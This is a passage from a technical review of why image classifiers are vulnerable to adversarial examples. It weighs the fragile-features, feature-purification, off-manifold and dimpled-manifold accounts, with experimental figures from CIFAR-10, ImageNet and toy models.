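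That estimate is probably too high. The testers also mislabelled around 300 of the unaltered pictures, so the attack caused only about two-thirds of their errors. Under a stricter count, an image is valid if at least two of four labellers (the three people and the AI model GPT-4) got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. This gives a lower figure of 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

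Three colleagues are a small sample, and they knew the project. The attacks were also optimized to fool the network. Attacks optimized to confuse people might produce more invalid images, so 90.46% does not measure human robustness. The match with the plateau may be a coincidence, because the plateau ranges from 84% to 90% depending on the assumptions.

Even so, the case for class separation assumes that a change of 8/255 almost never alters what people see, and the test weakens that assumption. In CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, a change of that size apparently can alter what people see in several images out of every hundred, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. A classifier that scored 100% on this benchmark would sometimes have to disagree with people about what an image shows.

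Invalid images account for only part of the shortfall. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. It still fails on 1,902 valid images, which the three testers recognised about 83% of the time.

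## Does adversarial training work by discarding predictive but fragile features?

Prach and Lampert found that a standard network could classify most CIFAR-10 images from a faint residue that an attacker could easily erase. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard networks rely heavily on patterns like this, and that adversarial examples work by reversing them. On this view, a network is vulnerable because it has learned patterns that do predict the class but that an attacker can reverse, and adversarial training makes it stop using them.

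### Robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define three terms:

- A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so that it helps to predict the label.
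- A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within its ball, to make y × f(x) as low as possible.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

Standard training rewards a feature only for being useful, but in adversarial training a non-robust feature does more harm than good.

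### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data on which this change of features must reduce accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x_1, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, with mean ηy, like those in Tramèr and Boneh's example of two conflicting norms.

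With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, as in that example, the weak features together give the right label 99.9% of the time. For an input with label +1, an l_infinity attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 shifts their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, so they give the wrong label 99.9% of the time. If p = 0.95, x_1 is right only 95% of the time, but the same attacker can lower it only from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign.

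A better classifier can't avoid the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, 95% of inputs have an x_1 that points to the right label and weak features that point to the wrong one. The 5% of unaltered inputs whose x_1 is wrong look exactly the same. When x_1 and the weak features disagree, a classifier that follows x_1 is right about the attacked inputs and wrong about the unaltered ones. Each percentage point of clean error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Using x_1 alone gives 95% on both. In general, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

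The earlier calculation showed that adversarial training of a linear classifier keeps only features whose average association with the label is stronger than ε. Here the association is 0.9 for x_1 and 0.03 for each weak feature, so setting ε to 0.06 eliminates all 10,000 weak features. Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for a support vector machine when the weak features are slightly stronger. Standard training gives the machine more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both equal to p.

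A linear classifier that separates the MNIST digits 5 and 7 behaved similarly. Standard training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, even though it used no attacks.

For deep networks, their evidence is visual. The input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible parts of the picture, while those of standard networks look like noise. When the attack budget is much larger than in training, adversarial examples for a robust network often look like real members of another class.

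### Standard training on robustified images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by editing the training set instead of the training method. They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an l_2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the robust network's last hidden layer nearly matched those of x. They gave the adjusted image the label of x. Features that the robust network does not use should then come from the unrelated image and be useless for predicting the label.

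They trained a new network on these images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they made a second set of images by matching the responses of a standard network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l_2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
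| Standard, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images matched to the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at a radius of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. PGD with up to 2,500 steps lowered robust accuracy by no more than 2 points, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the result. The effect also appeared when the new network had a different architecture from the original.

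However, the new network is far less robust than the one that supplied its features, especially at 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the difference between the edited images and real ones, and part to poor generalisation. The experiment also needs an adversarially trained network to make the images, so it shows that some of that network's robustness can be transferred through its features, but not how adversarial training produces those features.

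### Training on images that look mislabelled

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a target class, used PGD with an l_2 budget of 0.5 to make a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the image with the target. A person might see an ordinary cat labelled "dog". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. They did the same on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3.

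| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| A random target for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, all training images that look like one class, such as cats, share the same wrong label, so a network that relied on what people see would get almost every test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy on ten classes means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

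Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks: networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. They trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questions the experiment with random targets. When the labels are initially unrelated to the images, an attack can add a faint trace of a robust feature, and a new network can learn from that trace. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust linear features alone. Its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set was 23.5%, well above chance, when trained on the random-target images, but only 6.8% when trained on the next-class images. Goh therefore considers the next-class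 version much stronger evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that they designed that version partly to rule out such leakage.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. His attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten other networks confident in the true class. The perturbation can then exploit only the quirks of the one network. He compared it with PGD by repeating the next-class experiment with both attacks:

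| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | After training on the examples: correct labels | After training: next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l_infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l_infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l_2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l_2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fool the original network on more than 98% of images. But a network trained on Nakkiran's examples learns only to associate what is visible in each image with the wrong label, so it labels cats as the next class and gets almost no test image right.

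Nakkiran also shows that adversarial examples can arise in data with no fragile features. His images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier is robust to very large perturbations. But when a ResNet-18 is trained until it fits 99.9% of 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changes its prediction on nearly every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gives a robust network.

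Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful fragile features would remain. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

They also say that networks trained on their next-class images learn the fragile association better than the visible one. Nakkiran's PGD results show that this depends on the attack. His networks learned the fragile association better from l_2 examples (33.2% against 27.3%), but the visible one better from l_infinity examples (40.4% against 23.7%).

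Discarding features cannot fully explain why adversarial training works. Nakkiran's perturbations lie in the same balls as PGD's, so a robust network has to resist both kinds.

Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the new network might just be copying the old one (distillation). Engstrom and colleagues replied that they do mean the new network copies the old one's features, and that this could not make it accurate on real test images unless those features were useful. Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature is harder to answer. He argued that for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that matches it on all real data and differs only elsewhere, so every data set has non-robust features by that definition. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their experiments show something more specific than their definitions capture.

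*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on biomedical images and reports that predictive but fragile features are widespread in them. It uses random targets, so Goh's concern about leakage applies to it too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which do not.

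### Fragile features as narrow directions

Ilyas and colleagues also describe a mathematical model in which non-robust features come purely from the shape of the data. The model has two Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the mean divided by the variance along it, so it relies heavily on directions in which the classes are close together but very narrow.

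For example, suppose the class means are at ±1 in one direction, with standard deviation 0.5, and at ±0.1 in another, with standard deviation 0.03. The weights are 1/0.25 = 4 for the wide direction and 0.1/0.0009 = 111 for the narrow one. An l_2 attacker can cross the narrow gap with a very small step.

For small budgets, adversarial training learns the correct means but overestimates the variances. A variance s becomes

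s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ depends on the budget. If 1/λ is 0.1, the wide direction's variance rises from 0.25 to 0.43, and the narrow direction's rises from 0.0009 to 0.11. The weights become 2.3 and 0.9:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | l_2 change that flips an input at the class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 99.995% | 0.14 |
| Adversarially trained, 1/λ = 0.1 | 98.1% | 0.97 |
| Wide direction only | 97.7% | 1.00 |

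Adversarial training has nearly discarded the narrow direction, which lowers accuracy by about 2 points. The direction is fragile only because the data vary more in some directions than in others, while the attacker measures distance the same way in all of them. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, vulnerability in this model is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction. In this case, the feature and geometric explanations are the same.

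### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that adversarial training removes a small contaminated part of each feature that standard training has already found. In their account, it mostly doesn't discard features or learn new ones.

They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network on data that follow a sparse coding model, a common model of images. Each input combines noise with fewer than √d patterns from a set of d orthogonal patterns. The label depends on a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. Standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training with a one-step gradient attack reaches nearly perfect robust accuracy against every perturbation of the same size, including those the attack does not find.

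Gradient descent causes the contamination. Each update moves a unit's weights towards every pattern that correlates with the label. The unit therefore learns its main pattern along with traces of many others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

A simplified calculation shows why such a mixture is dangerous. Let d be 10,000, and let inputs have length 1. Suppose the mixture contains every pattern with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, depending on which label it supports. A clean input contains only a few patterns, so its score on the mixture is typically about 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture changes that score by 0.1, ten times its typical size. If all patterns count equally towards the label, the sign of the score gives the correct label on clean, noise-free inputs. The mixture is therefore a useful non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but it is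 spread across the network's units instead of having units of its own.

A ReLU unit can filter out the mixture by outputting zero for weak signals and activating only on its main pattern. Linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot do this, and Allen-Zhu and Li prove that none of them is robust on these data, although a linear classifier can be accurate. This result fits the experiments in which small networks failed under PGD training.

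One test of the idea on CIFAR-10 compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 units at their random start, after standard training and after adversarial training. Standard training changed most units almost completely, leaving a cosine similarity to their starting weights of about 0.2 or less. Adversarial training then started from the standard-trained weights and changed them much less, leaving a similarity of about 0.8 or more, yet it raised ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%. Starting from trained weights makes a high similarity more likely, so the comparison shows that small changes to existing features can be enough to improve robustness, but not that adversarial training from a random start would find the same features.

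### Strong, rare patterns against weak, common ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study how training favors some features over others. Each input consists of patches, like small regions of a photograph. A few patches contain a strong robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many others contain a weak non-robust one, such as a faint texture. The model is a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU.

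In their simulation, each input has 16 patches. One contains the robust feature with strength 2, and the other 15 contain the non-robust feature with strength 1. Early in training, the network's weight on a feature grows at a rate proportional to the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. The network therefore learns the non-robust feature faster. Once it classifies the training data correctly, the gradient shrinks and the robust feature remains mostly unlearned.

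An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can replace a non-robust feature of strength 1 with another class's, but can only reduce a robust feature of strength 2 to 0.8. Adversarial training then has two phases. At first, the network learns the non-robust feature, as it does in standard training. Once it relies on that feature enough for the attack to erase it, the network stops learning it but continues to learn the robust one, which eventually dominates. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose.

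Li and Li prove that this happens in general if the robust feature is much stronger in each patch but the non-robust one is much more common. But if the single robust patch had strength 3, its sum would be 27, against 15 for the non-robust feature, and standard training should favour the robust feature from the start.

They observed a similar pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Using the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they made a robust and a non-robust version of each data set and tracked how well networks classified each version during training. With standard training, networks mainly learned to classify the non-robust version. Adversarial training suppressed this learning and improved accuracy on the robust version. The test is somewhat circular, because they used an adversarially trained network to define which features counted as robust. The proof covers only shallow networks and one-step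 attacks.

Both proofs assume data that a robust classifier can fit. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input is made of a few clear patterns, and Li and Li assume that some features are too strong for the attacker to erase. Li and Li also set the perturbation budget far below the distance between classes, citing the measured separation of image data sets. The explanations are therefore partly geometric, and nobody has shown that photographs satisfy either model. But the proofs do show how adversarial training can find a robust classifier that standard training misses, while the theorem of Pal and colleagues shows only that one exists.

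### The accuracy cost today

If adversarial training gives up useful features, clean accuracy should fall. Bunzel's VanillaBench measures the drop by comparing the networks on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Each gap in the table is the robust networks' mean clean accuracy minus that of their undefended counterparts, in percentage points:

| Data and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to matched design | Gap, exact matches only |
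|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, l_infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, l_infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 networks) |

Two of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks had no suitable match, so the 7.6-point average covers the other 96. Individual gaps range from 0.1 to 15.8 points. The undefended accuracies come from published papers and code collections, not from new training runs. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original training recipes instead of later, improved ones, which probably understates that gap.

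The matched comparison also leaves out the accuracy lost by using an older design. The best undefended CIFAR-10 network has 99.5% accuracy, 12.0 points above the average robust network. The ten most robust networks average 93.65%. Across the four groups, only two robust networks beat their matched counterparts, both by less than half a point.

### Is the cost avoidable?

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a robust classifier must lose accuracy, but Yang and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the model does not describe images. Its Gaussian classes overlap, whereas differently labelled images in the standard data sets are more than 2ε apart. If the whole classes, and not only the images in the data sets, are that far apart, then some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust, so current training methods must cause the loss of accuracy.

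We cannot settle this by measuring distances within a sample, as the example of random static showed. If we drew 50,000 examples from the Tsipras model with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels would be about 4.4 apart in the l_infinity norm, or 36 times the 2ε of 0.12. For CIFAR-10, the ratio is only about 3.4. The Tsipras data provably has the trade-off, yet it would pass the separation test far more easily than photographs do.

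Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images but only 83.5% on test images, while a standard network had 100% and 93.8%. Adversarial training thus reduced clean accuracy almost entirely on new images. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%, though standard training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10.

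Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from poor generalisation, but a shortage of robust features could produce the same results. If some images are recognisable only by fragile features, a large robust network can memorise such images in the training set but will fail on similar new ones.

Adding data should help separate the two explanations. In the Tsipras model, no amount of data raises a robust classifier's accuracy above p. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the full data sets. But since then, larger networks and millions of generated images have raised clean and robust accuracy together. The 2023 WideResNet-70-16, trained on 50 million generated images, has 93.25% clean accuracy, about 2 points below the 95.34% that Bunzel uses for an undefended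 network of similar design. The undefended network was trained without generated images, so the comparison slightly favours the robust one. Even so, most of the original loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was evidently avoidable. There is less sign of this on CIFAR-100, where even the smallest matched gap is 6.9 points.

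## Does the shape of a network's decision regions explain more than the shape of the data?

Photographs fill so little of the space of possible images that two networks can agree on nearly all photographs and disagree almost everywhere else. Standard training checks a network's labels only at the training images. If a small change to a photograph moves it into a region without photographs, the training data do not determine which label belongs there. Several researchers therefore attribute adversarial examples to the way networks label the space around the data. On this view, adversarial training helps by adding labelled images to that space.

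### Directions that lead off the data

This off-manifold view assumes that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the surface changes one plausible picture into another, for example by turning a dog's head, while moving off it produces pictures that no camera would take. Haldar and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary locally in a few dozen directions at most, so most directions lead off the surface.

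Standard training does not remove a network's sensitivity to directions in which the training data do not vary. When all the training inputs lie on a flat surface P through the origin, each gradient update changes a first-layer unit's weights by a combination of those inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input is large in the directions perpendicular to P, and that it is larger when P has fewer dimensions. The proof requires data that lie exactly on a flat surface, which photographs do not, and a penalty on the size of the weights would gradually shrink their perpendicular part.

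### Why balls cover the neighbourhood poorly

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that vulnerability depends on codimension, which is the number of dimensions of the input space minus that of the surface the data lie on. A robust classifier must be right at every point within ε of this surface. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, however few the surface has. Adversarial training uses only the balls around a finite set of training points, and in high codimension these balls cover very little of the tube.

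When training points lie on a square grid just dense enough for their ε-balls to cover a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, the balls fill at most π/d of the tube of points within ε of the sheet. That is 3% for d = 100 and 0.1% for d = 3,072. Nearly all of a high-dimensional tube is almost ε away from the sheet, and at that distance each ball covers only a small area directly above its centre.

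A learner that guarantees correct labels only inside balls can therefore need far more data than nearest-neighbour classification. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the two on a pair of parallel k-dimensional sheets, one per class, with a gap of 2 between them. The balls have radius 1, the largest possible without overlap between the classes. To be right everywhere within ε of the sheets, each method needs a training point close to every point on them:

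- The ball learner needs one within √(1 − ε²).
- The nearest-neighbour rule needs one within 2√(1 − ε).

The number of training points grows as the k-th power of the density along each direction, so the ball learner needs 2^k/(1 + ε)^(k/2) times as many. For k = 20 and ε = 0.5, this factor is about 18,000.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used PGD training with an l_2 budget of 1 on 450 points from two-dimensional sheets. They still found adversarial examples at smaller budgets, and these became easier to find as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 points made the network more robust, but still less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule with 450 points, which made no errors.

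The theorem allows the ball learner to answer arbitrarily outside the balls, but real networks do better. The best ones correctly classify about three-quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 test images, none of which were in the training set. The nearest-neighbour rule is not a practical substitute. The data it needs also grows exponentially with k, and on MNIST an attack designed for it succeeded, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues withstood the same images.

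### Attacks that stay on the surface

If accurate networks are fooled because inputs leave the surface, attacks confined to the surface should mostly fail. Testing this requires knowing where the surface is, so researchers have built data sets from formulas.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and applied shifts, rotations and other distortions. The images that the distortion settings can produce form a manifold. An on-manifold attack changes these settings, while an ordinary attack changes the pixels. For each ordinary adversarial example, they searched for the closest image on the manifold and almost always got the original image back, which means the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

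On-manifold adversarial examples also existed, but they behaved like ordinary mistakes. As the training set grew, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often and test error fell. Pixel attacks kept succeeding about as often, except against adversarially trained networks, where more data reduced their success. For real images, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold with generative models, and training on on-manifold attacks helped less where those models were poor.

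Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, ran a larger version of the test. Their 60 × 60 images show curves, and the network must decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program can compute the right answer for any curve, including one changed by an attack. A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million such images had 98.75% accuracy. The most effective of nine on-manifold attack sizes lowered this to 94.8%. A pixel attack with an l_2 length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered it to 12.86%.

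Kindermans and Staats then trained the network on images with Gaussian noise added, which thickens the surface. This also prevented about 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly on curves that a tiny change would switch between crossing and non-crossing, and people find those hard too. In this task, at least, filling in the neighbourhood of the data removed most of the blatant mistakes.

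Other evidence for the off-manifold view is weaker than it looks, because in high codimension almost any direction is nearly perpendicular to the data surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angles of FGSM perturbations for networks trained on two circles. In codimension 1, where each point on a circle has one perpendicular direction, 88% of perturbations were within 10° of it, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, 93% of perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular, but more than 99.9% of random directions would be too.

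Adversarial examples also don't require high codimension. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, only one direction leads off each sphere, and PGD found errors while staying on the sphere.

### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an account of how the decision boundary comes to lie so close to the data. They trained a small network on points of two classes scattered over a horizontal sheet in a three-dimensional box. Within a few epochs, the boundary moved close to the whole sheet, which they call clinging, rather than forming vertical walls between the classes. It then developed shallow dimples that took it just below the points of one class and just above those of the other. Every point ended up a short vertical distance from the boundary, even if the nearest point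 of the other class was far away.

In this model, perturbations look like noise because they lead off the sheet, in directions unrelated to the other class. Adversarial training deepens the dimples because the boundary must also pass beyond the attacked images. The shortest way across the boundary then runs partly along the sheet, which would explain why perturbations for robust networks resemble the target class, as Tsipras and colleagues observed.

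The model also gives another explanation for the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on seemingly mislabelled images. Suppose cats are at height 0 and the first network's boundary runs below them at −ε. The attack moves a cat down to −2ε and relabels it "dog". A new network then has to place its boundary above that image, at about −ε again. Real cats at height 0 are still above the boundary, so the new network classifies them correctly.

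This reading assumes that both networks bend their boundaries in the same directions. Nakkiran's perturbations also crossed the first network's boundary, but a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the real classes. Shamir and colleagues list the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as their main open problem, while shared non-robust features would explain it directly.

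For photographs, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and reconstructs it. They then compared how far PGD had to move an image with and without a restriction to the estimated surface. If the network's gradient pointed in a random direction, a restriction to k out of n dimensions would typically multiply the distance by √(n/k), which gives a baseline:

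| Data | Dimensions of the estimated surface | Measured increase in distance | Increase for a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet, two classes | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

On-manifold attacks need much larger changes, but CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where perturbations favor off-manifold directions more than the number of those directions would predict. The estimated manifold is also crude. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation has an l_2 length of about 0.3, and the reconstruction error that Shamir and colleagues report implies that a typical image is farther than that from its own reconstruction.

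The directions outside such a surface also contain information. Prach and Lampert's network could still classify most CIFAR-10 images from the directions in which the images vary least. Some of what this account treats as leftover space therefore contains predictive but fragile features.

### Measuring a network's confident regions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study whole regions of image space, including parts far from any photograph. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they proceed as follows:

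1. Draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Take a step in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class, and cut any pixel values outside the range back to 0 or 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They then estimate the dimension from up to a million samples, using two methods. The participation ratio compares the variances λ₁, λ₂, ... of the samples along their principal components:

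(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

If the samples vary equally in m directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is m.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates the dimension of data by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should be below 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for 20 dimensions and 1.0014 for 500. In high dimensions, the method underestimates the dimension unless it has exponentially many samples. Its estimates were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

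| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard network, 0% robust accuracy | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Fast FGSM-trained network of Wong and colleagues, 43.21% | 1,397 to 3,016 | At least 295 to 470 |
| Most robust networks | About 250 | At least 150 |

Across 18 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to 73.71%, both estimates fell as robust accuracy rose. Samples from most regions looked like static, but a few of the smallest regions of the most robust networks produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer. Those regions had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

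The same trend held on ImageNet. Decision regions of a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, the ratio was above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom". It was about as high for a string of random letters.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with almost as many dimensions as the space must come close to every image. They support this with a toy model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

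(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The difference between two random pixel values has variance 1/6, and the ellipsoid cannot reduce it in those directions. The second term is the distance that remains in the other d directions if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

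In the simulation, the radii range from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 250, the second term is zero and the squared distance is 2,822/6, or about 470. With d = 3,060, the formula gives about 13. The simulation gives a higher value, about 50, for ellipsoids of full dimension, probably because the formula replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

Measurements on the trained networks show the same pattern. Starting from static, gradient ascent travelled a squared distance of about 600 to reach the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero to reach the highest-dimensional ones. The distances were slightly smaller when it started from photographs.

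However, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3. Even in the toy model, this is too little to reach a region with 3,060 dimensions. The most robust networks' regions appear to be hundreds of units away, yet attacks still make these networks mislabel more than a quarter of the test images. An attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class has a higher probability than the right one, which can happen without reaching a point where the network is 90% sure of a wrong class.

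### Problems with the dimension estimates

Starting the samples from static largely determines the result for standard networks. A million images of pure static have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's. A tiny change to static is enough to make such a network confident, so its samples are still essentially static. Networks that need larger changes produce samples with more structure and a lower ratio. The measured link between dimension and distance is therefore partly an artifact of the method.

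The participation ratio is also a poor measure of volume. If static varies equally in all 3,072 directions, stretching it along one of them until that direction holds a fifth of the total variance lowers the ratio from 3,072 to about 25, even though the set becomes larger. A ratio of 250 therefore does not show that a network has closed off the other 2,800 directions. The main directions in which samples from robust networks' regions vary overlap those of natural images only slightly more than expected by chance, so these regions do not shrink neatly onto the photographs either.

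Comparing networks at a fixed probability of 0.9 could also make robust networks' regions look smaller than they would at a comparable level of confidence. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of at least 0.95, while robust networks usually give 0.6 to 0.7, so the threshold includes many ordinary photographs for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one. Salvatore and colleagues could not get the network of Bartoldson and colleagues to reach 0.9 at all for the horse class. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant would also change the size of its perceptual manifolds without changing its labels, and therefore its robust accuracy would stay the same.

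The comparison with people has a similar flaw. The figure of about 10 dimensions describes the photographs in a data set, but the network's figure describes all the images the network would assign to a class. People also recognize a cat in a picture with faint noise in every pixel, so the set of images they would call a cat extends in all 3,072 directions. Nobody has sampled that set the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks' regions.

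*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) uses a different estimator that could provide a check. It takes flat slices through image space and searches each one for an input that the network classifies confidently. A random line in three-dimensional space will often hit a large sheet but will almost always miss a wire. Similarly, a slice needs more dimensions to reliably meet a region of lower dimension, so the smallest number that works gives an estimate of the region's dimension. This method does not depend on how the samples vary, but it still needs a confidence threshold.

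### Must a robust network have small regions?

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that networks cannot become robust unless their perceptual manifolds become about as low-dimensional as those of people. If any robust classifier exists, this is not true of all possible classifiers. Suppose we change a robust classifier so that it answers "cat" with 99% confidence on nearly all static. Its cat region now fills most of the cube, but its robust accuracy stays the same because no small perturbation turns a photograph into static. The robust classifier in Pal and colleagues' proof can be changed in the same way, since the proof allows any prediction far from the data.

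Small regions are not sufficient for robustness either. Someone could give a standard network a filter that detects static and then assigns every class a probability of 0.1. The network's confident regions would lose almost all their volume, but attacks on photographs would work as before.

The ellipsoid argument doesn't cover these cases because its region has a random centre, whereas training places a network's regions in relation to the data. The correlation across the 18 networks is still informative, since neither counterexample resembles a network that ordinary training would produce. Salvatore and colleagues also point out that nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions. But the more robust networks differ in other ways too, including size, training data and prediction confidence, and any of these could affect the estimates.

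### How the two accounts fit together

Even when the geometry of the data allows a robust classifier to exist, a network can still label the space around the data badly. A localised distribution, which puts nearly all its probability in a tiny volume, leaves the most space unconstrained. The low dimension that makes robustness possible in principle may therefore also make standard training less likely to produce a robust classifier.

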